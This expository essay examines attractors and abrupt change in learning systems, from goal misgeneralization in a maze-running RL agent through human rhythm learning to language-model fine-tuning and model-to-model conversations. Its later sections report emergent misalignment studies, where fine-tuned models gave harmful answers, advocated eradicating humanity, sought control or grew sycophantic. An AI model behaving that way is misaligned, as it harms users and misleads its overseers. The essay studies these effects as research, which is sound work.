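The move from π¹ to π²ᵇ came later when γ was higher, because a mouse following π¹ wastes moves by pushing against walls, and lost time reduces the return less when γ is close to 1. If the mouse is on the top row, ten cells from cheese in the corner, π¹ takes 20 steps on average to reach it. Going straight there raises the expected return by 0.19 when γ is 0.97, by 0.15 when it is 0.98 and by 0.09 when it is 0.99.

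A simple formula predicted the time of this move well:

number of updates ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 it gives about 990 updates. Raising γ to 0.99 adds 755, and raising α by 0.1 adds about 69. The effect of α is surprising because Elliott and colleagues argue that a higher α should increase the incentive to leave π¹. Evidently, the size of the incentive is not enough to predict how long a transition takes.

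With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the networks skipped π²ᵇ and went directly from π¹ to π³. Going straight to the corner gains little at this γ, while cheese elsewhere in the grid is common. In these runs the route and the target changed together, whereas in the others the route changed first. At α = 0.7 and γ = 0.98, some runs skipped π²ᵇ and others did not, although only their random seeds differed.

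None of this shows a bifurcation of the learning process. The settings were constant within each run, the twelve combinations are far apart, and a run that skips π²ᵇ can end at the same policy as one that does not. The extreme values of α are different. At α = 0 the cheese is always in the corner, so π²ᵃ is already optimal and training provides no incentive to change it. At α = 1 the corner is no better than any other cell, and the phases that favour it do not appear.

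### The corner or the cheese

A mouse that runs efficiently to an empty corner is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. This happens because the intended and unintended goals required much the same behaviour in training. The agent in the detailed run would have had this fault if training had stopped after 2,000 updates.

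Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, had earlier studied how α determines which of the two goals an agent learns, using the task that Elliott and colleagues simplified. Their grids were mazes in which each cell had a 25 per cent chance of containing a wall, and they used PPO, a more elaborate algorithm. They trained agents with α at 0, at 1, and at values between 0.00001 and 0.1, then tested them in mazes with randomly placed cheese.

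Until α reached about 10 per cent, the agents did poorly in these tests. They could still find their way, since they did well when the cheese was in the corner, but in the test mazes they often went to the corner instead of the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training permits this. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that fails completely in a share α of the mazes loses at most α in average return. Training that stops within ε of the optimum can therefore end with a corner-seeking agent whenever α is no greater than ε. The theorem does not show that this outcome is likely.

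The switch with α is less sharp than it appears in the average scores. For one agent at each setting, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting cell fixed and tried 122 positions for the cheese. As α increased, the agent found the cheese in more of these positions, but some agents had blind spots. An agent can pursue the cheese in some contexts and the corner in others, so a single critical α does not capture the gradual change across contexts.

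The critical α also depends on when training stops. In a second task, the cheese usually lay on a dish during training, and the mouse was tested with the two apart. At α = 0.1 per cent, agents trained for 200 million steps tended to go to the dish, but with further training they gradually stopped doing so. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to stop this. In the Bayesian formula, the transition also comes later when α is lower. If δλ stays at 202.52, lowering α from 0.6 to 0.01 in the open grid reduces δG sixtyfold and raises n* from about 4,570 to about 420,000. A threshold in α at the end of a fixed amount of training may therefore mean only that some agents had not yet reached the transition.

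The choice of training mazes can shift this threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that replay the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. For a corner-seeking mouse, these are mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so replaying them in effect raises α for as long as the mouse ignores the cheese. Agents trained this way on the corner task pursued the cheese when α was only 1 per cent. The methods became less reliable when such mazes were even rarer, because most of the methods could only replay or vary mazes that had already appeared.

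The way the agent's surroundings are encoded also affects which goal it learns. In the main version of the dish task, six of the network's input channels showed the dish and only one showed the cheese. When only one channel showed the dish, ordinary training fairly often produced an agent that went to the cheese, even at small α.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that the order of training can also affect the goal. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and then trained most of them on a second object. Afterwards they let the agents choose between two objects in new mazes. Agents still favoured features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object did not have them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change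 the final preferences considerably.

Two agents with the same final training settings can therefore have different targets because their earlier training differed, which resembles the hysteresis of the weight-decay model. Brown and Young trained their agents for three million steps in each stage, so the early preferences may be permanent, as in that model, or may fade with longer training.

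## Learning while acting: experiments on human movement

An agent's current targets are easy to define when its weights are frozen, because only the agent's state and its surroundings then change. Nobody can stop a person from learning in the same way. A juggler, for example, adjusts while the balls are in the air, and each throw determines which mistakes the next catch can correct. When learning is not much slower than acting, the parameters and the behaviour form one larger system, whose attractors can differ from those of the same agent with frozen parameters.

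We can see this in the system with a single gain k, whose state x runs away if k is below 1 and returns to zero if k is above 1. Now let k grow while the system runs:

dx/ds = (1 − k)x,  dk/ds = εx²

Here ε is the speed of learning. If k starts at 0 and x at 1, then x² = 1 + (2k − k²)/ε throughout learning. Without learning, k would stay at 0 and x would grow without bound. With learning, x settles at 0 and k at 1 + √(1 + ε). When ε is 1, x peaks at 1.41 and k ends at 2.41. When ε is 0.01, x peaks at 10 and k ends at 2.00.

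The behaviour also determines how much the learner learns, because k changes only while x is nonzero. A run that starts at x = 3 with ε = 1 ends with k at 4.16, whereas a run that starts at x = 0 leaves k at 0.

The opposite can happen too, as with the robot that should stop at the midpoint but went back and forth between its chargers for ever while slow training adjusted its bias h. Suppose it now corrects h by a simpler rule as it moves:

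dx/ds = h + x − x³,  dh/ds = −εx

Every frozen copy of this robot comes to rest at a charger, but the learning robot never does, because the joint system's only equilibrium is at the midpoint and is unstable for every positive ε. When ε is 0.01, the robot again waits near each charger in turn, in a cycle of about 190 time units. The frozen targets describe this motion fairly well, but the robot lags behind them. For example, when h has risen to 0.42, a frozen copy has only the right target, while the learner is still on the left, at about −0.54. When ε is 1, the robot swings back and forth every 6.7 time units, and the frozen targets barely describe its motion.

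### Ashby's ultrastable system

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, based a theory of adaptation on this kind of coupling in *Design for a Brain* (1952). An animal survives only if certain essential variables, such as its body temperature, stay within limits. Ashby proposed two feedback loops to keep them there. In the first, the animal and its environment act on each other while the animal's parameters stay fixed. The second loop acts only when an essential variable leaves its limits. It then changes the parameters in a sudden step, without information about which change would help. These steps repeat until the variable stays within its limits, and the animal then keeps the parameters it has. Ashby called such a system ultrastable and built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate the idea. Its four interacting units each had a switch with 25 positions, which gave 390,625 combinations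 to search.

In the system with one gain, suppose that x has to stay between −10 and 10, and that a switch picks a new k at random between 0 and 4 whenever x leaves this range. Three picks in four give a stable system, so the search is usually short. But the search can stop at a k of 1.05 as well as at a k of 3, although x returns to zero far more slowly with 1.05. If the environment later changes so that x grows by itself at a rate of 2 instead of 1, the learner with k at 1.05 can no longer keep x within the range and has to search again.

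The parameters of an ultrastable system are constant between steps, so a copy with frozen parameters describes its behaviour exactly then. The system's behaviour triggers each step, and a target can appear or vanish when the step occurs.

In *A Rosetta Stone for Connectionism*, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer (1990) gave a more general vocabulary for such systems. He compared neural networks with models of the immune system, chemical reactions and systems that learn rules. In all of them, he distinguished state dynamics, which change the activity of the parts, from parameter dynamics, which change the strengths of their connections. A third level, graph dynamics, changes which parts are connected. He usually assumed, but did not require, that the levels run at different speeds. He wrote that activities, strengths and connections are, strictly speaking, all states of one larger system, and that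 it is "just a convenience" to reserve the word "state" for the fastest level.

Elliot Saltzman and Kevin Munhall brought this distinction to the study of human skill in 1992. Saltzman, Nam and colleagues later used it in *The Distinctions Between State, Parameter and Graph Dynamics in Sensorimotor Control* to analyse how people perform and learn skilled movements, with speech as their main example. Experimenters can usually record only a person's movement, which is the state, and have to infer the parameters from it.

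### Practising a new rhythm with two hands

Moving two index fingers in rhythm is a good test case, because one number describes most of what matters. This is the relative phase φ, the lag between the two fingers as a fraction of a cycle, measured in degrees. At 0° both fingers flex together, and at 180° one flexes while the other extends. Most people can do these two patterns without practice and drift towards one of them when they try anything in between. In 1985 Haken, Kelso and Bunz proposed an equation for this:

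dφ/ds = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

With a and b positive, 0° is always an attractor, and 180° is one only if a is less than 4b. When a equals b, the boundary between their basins lies at about 104°. The ratio a/b rises as the fingers move faster, and at a critical speed the 180° pattern loses its stability and people switch to 0°. A change of context causes this bifurcation without any learning, as it does when the track tilts and a charger disappears.

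Zanone and Kelso (1992), in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, asked whether practice could add an attractor. Five right-handed people watched two lights that each blinked 1.75 times per second (above about 2.2, only the 0° pattern is stable) and tried to flex each finger when the light on its side came on. In practice trials, the left light lagged the right by 90°. Practice consisted of 15 trials of 20 seconds a day for five days, and participants saw after each trial how accurate and steady they had been.

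The experiment's main innovation was to test the whole range of patterns, not only the one people practised. In each test, the lights went from 0° to 180° in steps of 15°, with 20 seconds at each step and no feedback. People took this test four times a day, before the first block of five trials and after every block. Someone with an attractor at 90° should produce too large a phase when the lights show 75° and too small a phase when they show 105°. Their movements should also vary little from cycle to cycle in this range.

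The lights are part of the context, so each test put the participant through 13 contexts, whereas a test of a frozen network might start it from 13 states in one context. The lights also pull the fingers towards the required phase, so Zanone and Kelso had to infer a person's own attractors from the errors that remained despite this pull.

On average, participants made small errors and moved steadily only near 0° and 180° in the first test. By the last test they also did so near 90°, and their movements were biased towards 90° when the lights showed anything from about 60° to 105°. Variability within practice trials had halved, with most of the improvement in the first two days. A week later, participants reproduced the pattern from memory for a minute at a time, with a single light setting the pace, and a further test showed no significant change. Zanone and Kelso interpreted this as a phase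 transition from two attractors to three.

The individual results are more varied than this average. Participant T.M. started with attractors at 0° and 180°. Signs of a third, at 90°, appeared in the second test, after only five practice trials. In the later test that coincided with the first successful practice trials, responses clustered clearly near 90° and the 180° pattern almost disappeared. M.S. started with a middle attractor at about 115°, which moved quickly to 90° with practice and dominated most of the range by the end. S.B. and B.A. started much like M.S. and finished with attractors at 0°, 90° and 180°.

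The fifth participant, J.T., shows that an average can suggest a pattern the person hardly ever produces. Some of J.T.'s trials on the first day had a mean phase of about 135°, but within a trial the fingers stayed near 90° for four or five seconds, jumped to about 180°, stayed there for a while and jumped back. Zanone and Kelso interpret this as noise carrying J.T. between two attractors that did not themselves change.

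By Zanone and Kelso's own descriptions, only T.M. clearly began with two attractors and gained a third. The statistical support for the average change is also weaker than it looks, because their comparison of errors near 90° pools three settings of the lights for each person and treats the resulting 15 measurements as if they came from 15 people.

Participants may also have learned from the tests. Each test lasted 260 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a block of practice. Over the five days, participants spent about 87 minutes on tests and only 25 on practice. The tests gave no feedback, but during each one the lights showed the 90° pattern for 20 seconds. The settings always went upwards from 0°, so a person's phase at one setting could carry over to the next. Zanone and Kelso suggest that this fixed order, along with averaging, may explain why the first tests showed no clear pull towards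 0°.

### Gaining an attractor or moving one

M.S. and T.M. practised the same pattern but learned it in different ways, and later experiments focused on this difference. *Beyond the blank slate* (Kostrubiec, Zanone and colleagues, 2012) reviews these experiments and presents a model of them. It counts a pattern as stable if a person's average error and the standard deviation of the phase are both below 20°. According to the evidence it reviews, when the required rhythm is about one cycle per second, about three quarters of adults have two stable patterns before practice, at 0° and 180°. The remaining quarter have a third at 90°.

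In the main comparison, people with two attractors practised 90° and people with three practised 135°, so everyone had to learn a pattern midway between two they already had. Both groups became more accurate. Those who practised 90° gained a new attractor there and kept the old ones. In one participant's data, the error fell suddenly while the movements briefly became more variable, and then both error and variability declined. For those who practised 135°, the existing attractor at 90° moved gradually to 135° and no new one was added. Their variability was low from the start and hardly changed.

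A month after practice, people who had learned 90° could still produce it, but people who had learned 135° could not. A further experiment measured attention by having participants respond quickly to occasional signals while moving. Learning 90° took a lot of attention at first and less later, while learning 135° took little throughout.

The groups in this comparison practised different patterns, so the difference in memory might be due to 135° being harder to retain, regardless of what a person could do beforehand. There is better evidence about the route learning takes. Kostrubiec and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with only two attractors practised 135°. These learners first developed an attractor at 90°, which they had not been asked to learn, and then moved it towards 135°. People who already had the middle attractor and practised the same pattern only had to move it.

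Learning changed the set of targets as a whole, including patterns that nobody had practised. A new attractor at 90° brought another at −90°, where the other hand leads, and a shift from 90° to 135° brought a matching shift on the negative side.

Learners in other tasks show similar differences. *Qualitative and quantitative change in the dynamics of motor learning*, by Liu, Mayer-Kress and Newell, reports that among people trying to keep a roller ball spinning, only those who learned the skill showed a bifurcation, and their performance became more variable before it. *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing*, an exploratory study, suggests that climbers who can already move side-on to the wall improve steadily, while those who favour facing it improve little at first and then suddenly.

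### The learning process in the model

Kostrubiec and colleagues reproduced both routes with an extended version of the equation for two fingers. The phase moves downhill on a landscape with two parts:

V(φ) = −Σ aₙ cos nφ − c·B(φ)

The first part is a sum of cosines whose coefficients aₙ change with practice and keep their values afterwards. The second part adds two dips, B, at plus and minus the phase the person is practising. The strength of these dips, c, grows during practice and fades soon after it ends.

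A single number λ stands for the amount of learning. For a person with two attractors who practises 90°, a₁ is 1, a₂ is 3, a₄ is 0.6λ and c is 0.5λ, and the dips in the landscape become narrower as λ rises. At first the landscape only changes shape, but near λ = 2 a new attractor and an unstable equilibrium appear together in a fold. By λ = 5 the new attractor is at about 89°. It moves by less than a degree when c fades, because a₄ is enough to maintain it.

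For a person with three attractors, a₄ is already 3, while a₃ is 0.6λ and c is 0.9λ. The middle attractor moves smoothly from about 88° at the start to about 131° at λ = 5. Its position depends heavily on the temporary dips, and when c fades it moves back to about 102°. The model therefore reproduces the difference in memory as well as the two routes.

This agreement shows that the two routes and the forgetting are compatible with one kind of landscape, but it doesn't explain why practice changes the landscape in this way. Kostrubiec and colleagues chose the coefficients separately for the two groups, and assumed "for simplicity" that the changing ones are proportional to λ. No equation in the model relates λ to the errors a learner makes or the feedback a learner receives. To match the memory results, Kostrubiec and colleagues also assumed that one part decays slowly and the other quickly.

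They also draw a stronger conclusion, that learning always works to make behaviour more stable and does not simply reduce error. The evidence for "always" is thin, because people who moved an existing attractor became more accurate but not noticeably steadier, as one would expect if they were reducing their error.

The experiments are good evidence that the same practice can change a person's targets abruptly or smoothly, depending on the targets the person has beforehand. The contrast between T.M. and M.S. compares only two people, but the later work with 135° supports it. In both routes, the experimenters observed a change in the attractors of behaviour. This is not evidence of a bifurcation of the learning process, because learners who start with different attractors can take different paths without one.

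The experiments also cannot show whether learning itself was abrupt. In the model, a new attractor appears suddenly when λ passes the fold, even if λ rises steadily. If λ instead jumped from 1 to 3 between two practice trials, the movements before and after would look the same as with a steady rise. Telling these cases apart requires tracking the parameters as well as the movements. For the brain, that means inferring changes in the connections between neurons over minutes or days from activity that varies within milliseconds. In *Linking fast and slow*, Medrano, Friston and Zeidman (2023) describe testing such changes as a pervasive challenge in neuroscience. With an artificial network, an experimenter can read the parameters directly at any moment.

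## Abrupt changes in language models

People never stop learning, but a language model normally keeps the same weights throughout a conversation, so its learning process is easy to separate from its behaviour. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights. In a conversation, each reply is added to the transcript, and the model reads the whole transcript before it writes again. When the model works as an agent, the transcript also includes the results of its actions, such as the output of a program it ran.

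In the earlier notation, the weights are θ. The state x is the transcript and anything else the agent can alter, such as files. The context c includes the standing instructions (the system prompt), the available tools and the choice of conversation partner. A transcript only grows, so it never returns exactly to an earlier state, and model output is usually partly random. A behavioural target therefore has to be a kind of text or outcome that nearly all runs reach from a range of starting points and return to after an interruption.

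### What single answers leave out

Many tests put one question to a model, record the answer and start afresh. The share of bad answers then describes only the first step from each starting point. Suppose two copies of a model talk to each other, and let x now measure how far the latest message leans towards some theme, with zero as neutral. Each message follows from the last by

x′ = tanh(gx + b)

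where b is the model's own slight bias and g is how strongly a reply builds on the message before it. If b is 0.01, the answer to a neutral question leans by 0.01, whatever the value of g. But the conversation settles at 0.02 if g is 0.5. If g is 1.2, the lean passes 0.3 by the twelfth message and settles at about 0.68. Training that raised g from 0.5 to 1.2 would change where the conversation ends up without affecting answers to neutral questions at all.

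When g is 1.2, there is also an attractor at −0.64, which a conversation approaches if its lean falls below −0.05. Answers to neutral questions do not reveal it. The rate of bad answers can therefore stay level while a new attractor appears, and it can also rise without a new attractor if the bias b gets stronger.

The two fine-tuning experiments described next have this limitation. Their training is also open-loop, since it uses recorded answers.

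### A sweep of preference training

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for abrupt changes in the learning process by varying one training setting in small steps. The training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let Δ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The loss for the pair is

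−log σ(βΔ)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Training widens the gap Δ. At the start, the push on Δ is proportional to the setting β. It falls to half its initial strength when Δ reaches about 1.1/β, which is 110 if β is 0.01 and 11 if β is 0.1.

Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure". A larger β does strengthen the push at the start of training, but it also makes the push fade sooner. In the usual derivation of DPO, β is the weight on a penalty for moving away from the original model, which suggests that a larger β means weaker pressure. The sweep is informative under either interpretation, because β stays constant within each run.

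Pollanen trained a fresh copy of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, for 200 steps at each of 13 values of β, then tested each copy on 14 short items. The score on each item compares the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, and is positive when the model favours the right one. Three items tested logic, and the others covered arithmetic, output format, negation and sycophancy, here meaning the tendency to agree with false claims. The preference margin in the table is the quantity that DPO is designed to increase.

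| β | Average logic score | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.65 | 3.1 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | 0.04 | 5.3 |
| 0.012 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | 5.0 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 8.3 |

In the main series of runs, the average logic score was positive only at β values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Training also changed in this narrow band. The average step-to-step change in the preference margin, which Pollanen calls roughness, fell by 37 per cent between 0.008 and 0.009. Two other models of similar size had no such band. Qwen-1.5-7B's scores changed smoothly with β, and LLaMA-2-7B's logic score stayed negative.

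The average logic score changed sign between β = 0.006 and 0.008, rising from −0.23 to 0.16, but no logic answer went from wrong to right. One logic item had a positive score at every β, another never did, and the third had one only at β = 0.001. The average was lowest at β = 0.001, even though the model favoured the right answer on two of the three items there. Logic scores from five runs at β = 0.006 with different random seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is large enough to explain some of the differences between neighbouring settings. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at β = 0.02, outside the band.

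Pollanen also looked for hysteresis, which a fold in the learning process can cause. One group of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was 0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second, and the average format score was −0.76 in the first and −1.02 in the second. However, the second group trained for twice as long, and no group spent all 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training might explain the difference. It is also unclear whether the weights had settled. If they had not, the two groups would differ even if they were converging to the same weights.

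These results show that the outcome of a short preference-training run can depend on β, on its history and on chance, but they do not establish a fold. They also concern capabilities more than goals. The sycophancy items come closest to measuring a goal, but there were only two of them, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. At β = 0.01, the sycophancy score was 1.25 in the main sweep but averaged −0.75 across the five hysteresis-test runs with the same setting.

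### Emergent misalignment and repeated fine-tuning

Other experiments measure harmful behaviour directly. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers advocated eradicating humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines this effect, called emergent misalignment, as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes and that a loss of ability does not explain. Both the prompts and the harmful content must lie outside the subject of the fine-tuning, so a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained to do so does not count.

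Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the weights change direction sharply during this kind of training, at about the time the misaligned behaviour appears. That would link an event in the learning process to an event in behaviour. Rao, Gong and colleagues tested this link in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) by repeatedly misaligning and realigning a model.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Some runs trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and others used the opposite order. To detect turns, they measured the displacements from the adapter's position at each step to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine between these two displacements is −1 if the path is straight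 and 1 if it doubles back.

In the first risky phase, the cosine rose suddenly near step 200. This spike did not recur in the later phases, when the path swung back and forth whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. The spike also did not match the changes in the rate of misaligned answers. Even a recurring turn would not have shown a bifurcation of the learning process, because a path can bend as it passes a saddle while all the settings stay constant. Switching between risky and safe data did change the settings, but in large steps, whereas a search for a bifurcation would have varied the mixture gradually.

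Rao and colleagues measured behaviour by putting eight harmless questions to every 25th checkpoint and sampling 50 answers to each question. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was above 50.

The rate of misaligned answers rose sharply in the first risky phase. About 40 safe examples then brought it down, and it stayed low when the risky training resumed. This apparent resistance, which looked like strong dependence on history, arose mostly because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a second round of risky training misaligned the model again.

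The rate itself is also a rough measure. If the true rate is 20 per cent, 400 independent answers give a standard error of 2 percentage points, but with only eight questions, choosing different ones could change the result by much more. The cut-off can make a change look more sudden than it is. If typical alignment scores fall from 35 to 25, many answers cross the cut-off within a short stretch of training.

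Domingues and colleagues built a broader test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets. For most datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no emergent misalignment. Some models had almost the same misalignment rate on the eight original questions but differed greatly in which behaviours had increased. Similarly, in an earlier study that they cite, models trained on insecure code tended towards seeking control and violating privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations.

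Two models with equal rates might therefore produce quite different outcomes in a long task. It may also be that neither has acquired a stable target and each just gives a bad answer now and then. To find out, an experimenter would have to let the models act for many steps and see where they end up.

### Where conversations settle

Experiments that feed a model's outputs back to it often have two copies of the same model talk to each other. Anthropic described the best-known case in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports its pre-release tests of the model. Anthropic gave two instances minimal instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of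 cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or nearly empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations in a sample, about 96 times each on average. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained for it.

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander (2025) suggested that the model has a slight bias towards such themes, too weak to notice in one answer, and that the bias grows when each message builds on the last. This corresponds to a small b and a g greater than 1 in the equation above. The explanation fits the gradual progression of the conversations, but the system card contains no measurement of g.

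The weights and the general set-up were fixed, but the random choice of words made each run different. The runs still converged, so their ending did not depend on an unusual sequence of words. This is evidence for an attractor, but it does not show how large the basin is, because the runs all began in much the same way, with two instances of one model and an invitation to talk freely.

Conversations between instances of a model can end differently when the model's weights change. Anthropic repeated the experiment for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. With Claude Opus 4.1, 32 per cent of conversations ended in spiritual bliss, but none did from the 4.5 generation onwards. Conversations shrank to exchanges of single emoji in 66 per cent of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57 per cent with Opus 4.6. With Mythos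 Preview, 55 per cent ended in coherent but circular discussion of the instances' failure to end the conversation. These models differ in many ways, and the comparison does not include the training steps between them, so it cannot show whether one ending replaced another abruptly.

The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, from the MATS research programme, comes closer to that question. It describes 30-turn conversations between copies of OLMo, an open model, at several checkpoints from its training. At step 6,000 of supervised fine-tuning, all five conversations got stuck repeating the same messages word for word. After a later stage of preference training, the conversations were varied and included programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Early in reinforcement learning they covered subjects such as physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300 four of the five had become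 exchanges of brief meditative phrases. The opening prompts were the same at every checkpoint, so the differences must come from the weights or from chance. The results cannot locate a stability boundary, though, because there were only five conversations per checkpoint and the checkpoints were far apart.

### Changes of context and partner

Context also affects how the conversation develops. When Anthropic let the instances of Claude Opus 4 end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before reaching the spiritual phase. The weights were the same, but the new option added another possible endpoint.

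Differences in instructions may also explain a conflict between two sets of results. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports five conversations of 60 messages for each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models tested, judged which of six phases each conversation had reached, and the last two phases counted as spiritual bliss. The conversations of Sonnet, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached these phases in the first half and stayed there, while those of the other three models mostly remained in earlier phases. Yet Anthropic found no such endings from the 4.5 generation onwards. The two experiments used different instructions and different criteria for spiritual bliss, so either could explain the conflict. Scoring both sets of transcripts by the same criteria would help to show which.

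Staying in a phase for the second half of a conversation is better evidence of a basin than ending in it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues add that models reached the spiritual region from different starting points. But all the conversations opened with "Hello!" under the same instructions, and different models are different dynamical systems. Varying the opening with a single model would test for a basin more directly.

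Their experiment also shows that a model's answer to a single question depends on the conversation before it. They placed finished conversations before 300 harmful requests on scientific subjects. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek responded safely markedly more often than without them, although their weights had not changed. The conversations' spiritual content may have had little to do with this, since a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer.

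Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, first between copies of one model and then between different models. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic. Conversations between copies of a model tended to end in a region characteristic of that model. The pattern remained when they replaced the roles of supporter and opponent with neutral ones, and three repetitions of selected debates ended in similar regions.

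One of Ko and Geiping's statistics is weaker evidence of separation between models than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and its nearest neighbour's by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They treat values above 1 as a sign of separation, but the value cannot fall below 1, because the distance between two sets of points includes the spread of both. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated runs are better evidence for the characteristic regions.

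When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. Both also moved a long way in other directions, so the result was not a simple average of their usual endpoints. Because a new partner stays for the whole conversation, changing partners is more like tilting the robot's track than pushing the robot. The comparison shows that the endpoint depends on the partner, but it does not show whether a conversation would recover from a brief disturbance.

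### Do interrupted conversations return?

None of these experiments systematically interrupted settled conversations and then left them alone to see whether they would return to the same state, but some of their results are relevant. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, Claude Opus 4 had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, and still entered the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions. This widens the range of starting points from which the model is known to reach the state, though most of these conversations did not reach it in that time.

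The MATS post reports that two copies of GPT-5.2, left to talk freely, tended to end up designing elaborate procedures and frameworks. To prevent this, the experimenter added a system prompt that forbade frameworks, structured formats and several related habits. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 one copy was offering a branching scheme for making decisions, and the last message was a set of rules for writing a paragraph. Because the prohibition was in force throughout, this was another change of context rather than a brief perturbation. When the prompt also asked the copies to talk about climbing, they stayed on that subject in all three runs, though they discussed it very technically.

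One transcript in the same post contains something like a natural interruption. Claude Sonnet and Grok had invented a ritual around an imaginary colour when Claude pointed out that they seemed to be stuck in a pattern, and Grok agreed. The conversation still ended with the two models exchanging nearly identical rows of symbols. A single example cannot show how often this happens, and the final loop differed from the ritual Claude had interrupted.

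Clusters of similar answers are weaker evidence still. In *mapping llm attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 1,000 long conversations from a public dataset and asked after each one which part of it felt "most alive". The answers formed five clusters, which Bricknell tentatively called attractors. But the model answered only once per conversation, so its behaviour had no time to settle, and a reader objected that the unusual question might have produced the clusters. An answer's cluster could also be predicted moderately well from the preceding conversation, which could reflect several basins but could equally mean that the model was responding to the subject matter.

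A more decisive experiment would keep the weights and instructions fixed, wait until a conversation had settled, insert a few messages on another subject and then let the models continue alone. Repeating this with interruptions of different sizes would show how far the basin extends. In the equation with g at 1.2, the lean returns to 0.68 after an interruption that moves it to 0.2, but goes to the other attractor after one that moves it to −0.2.

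The test is complicated by the earlier messages that remain in the transcript, because a model might return to the old subject simply by copying them. Deleting the text from before the interruption would rule this out, but it would also alter the state. This is less of a problem when a model repeatedly paraphrases a text, working each time from only the latest version. Ko and Geiping cite such experiments in which the text ended up alternating between two versions, a cycle that does not depend on a growing transcript.
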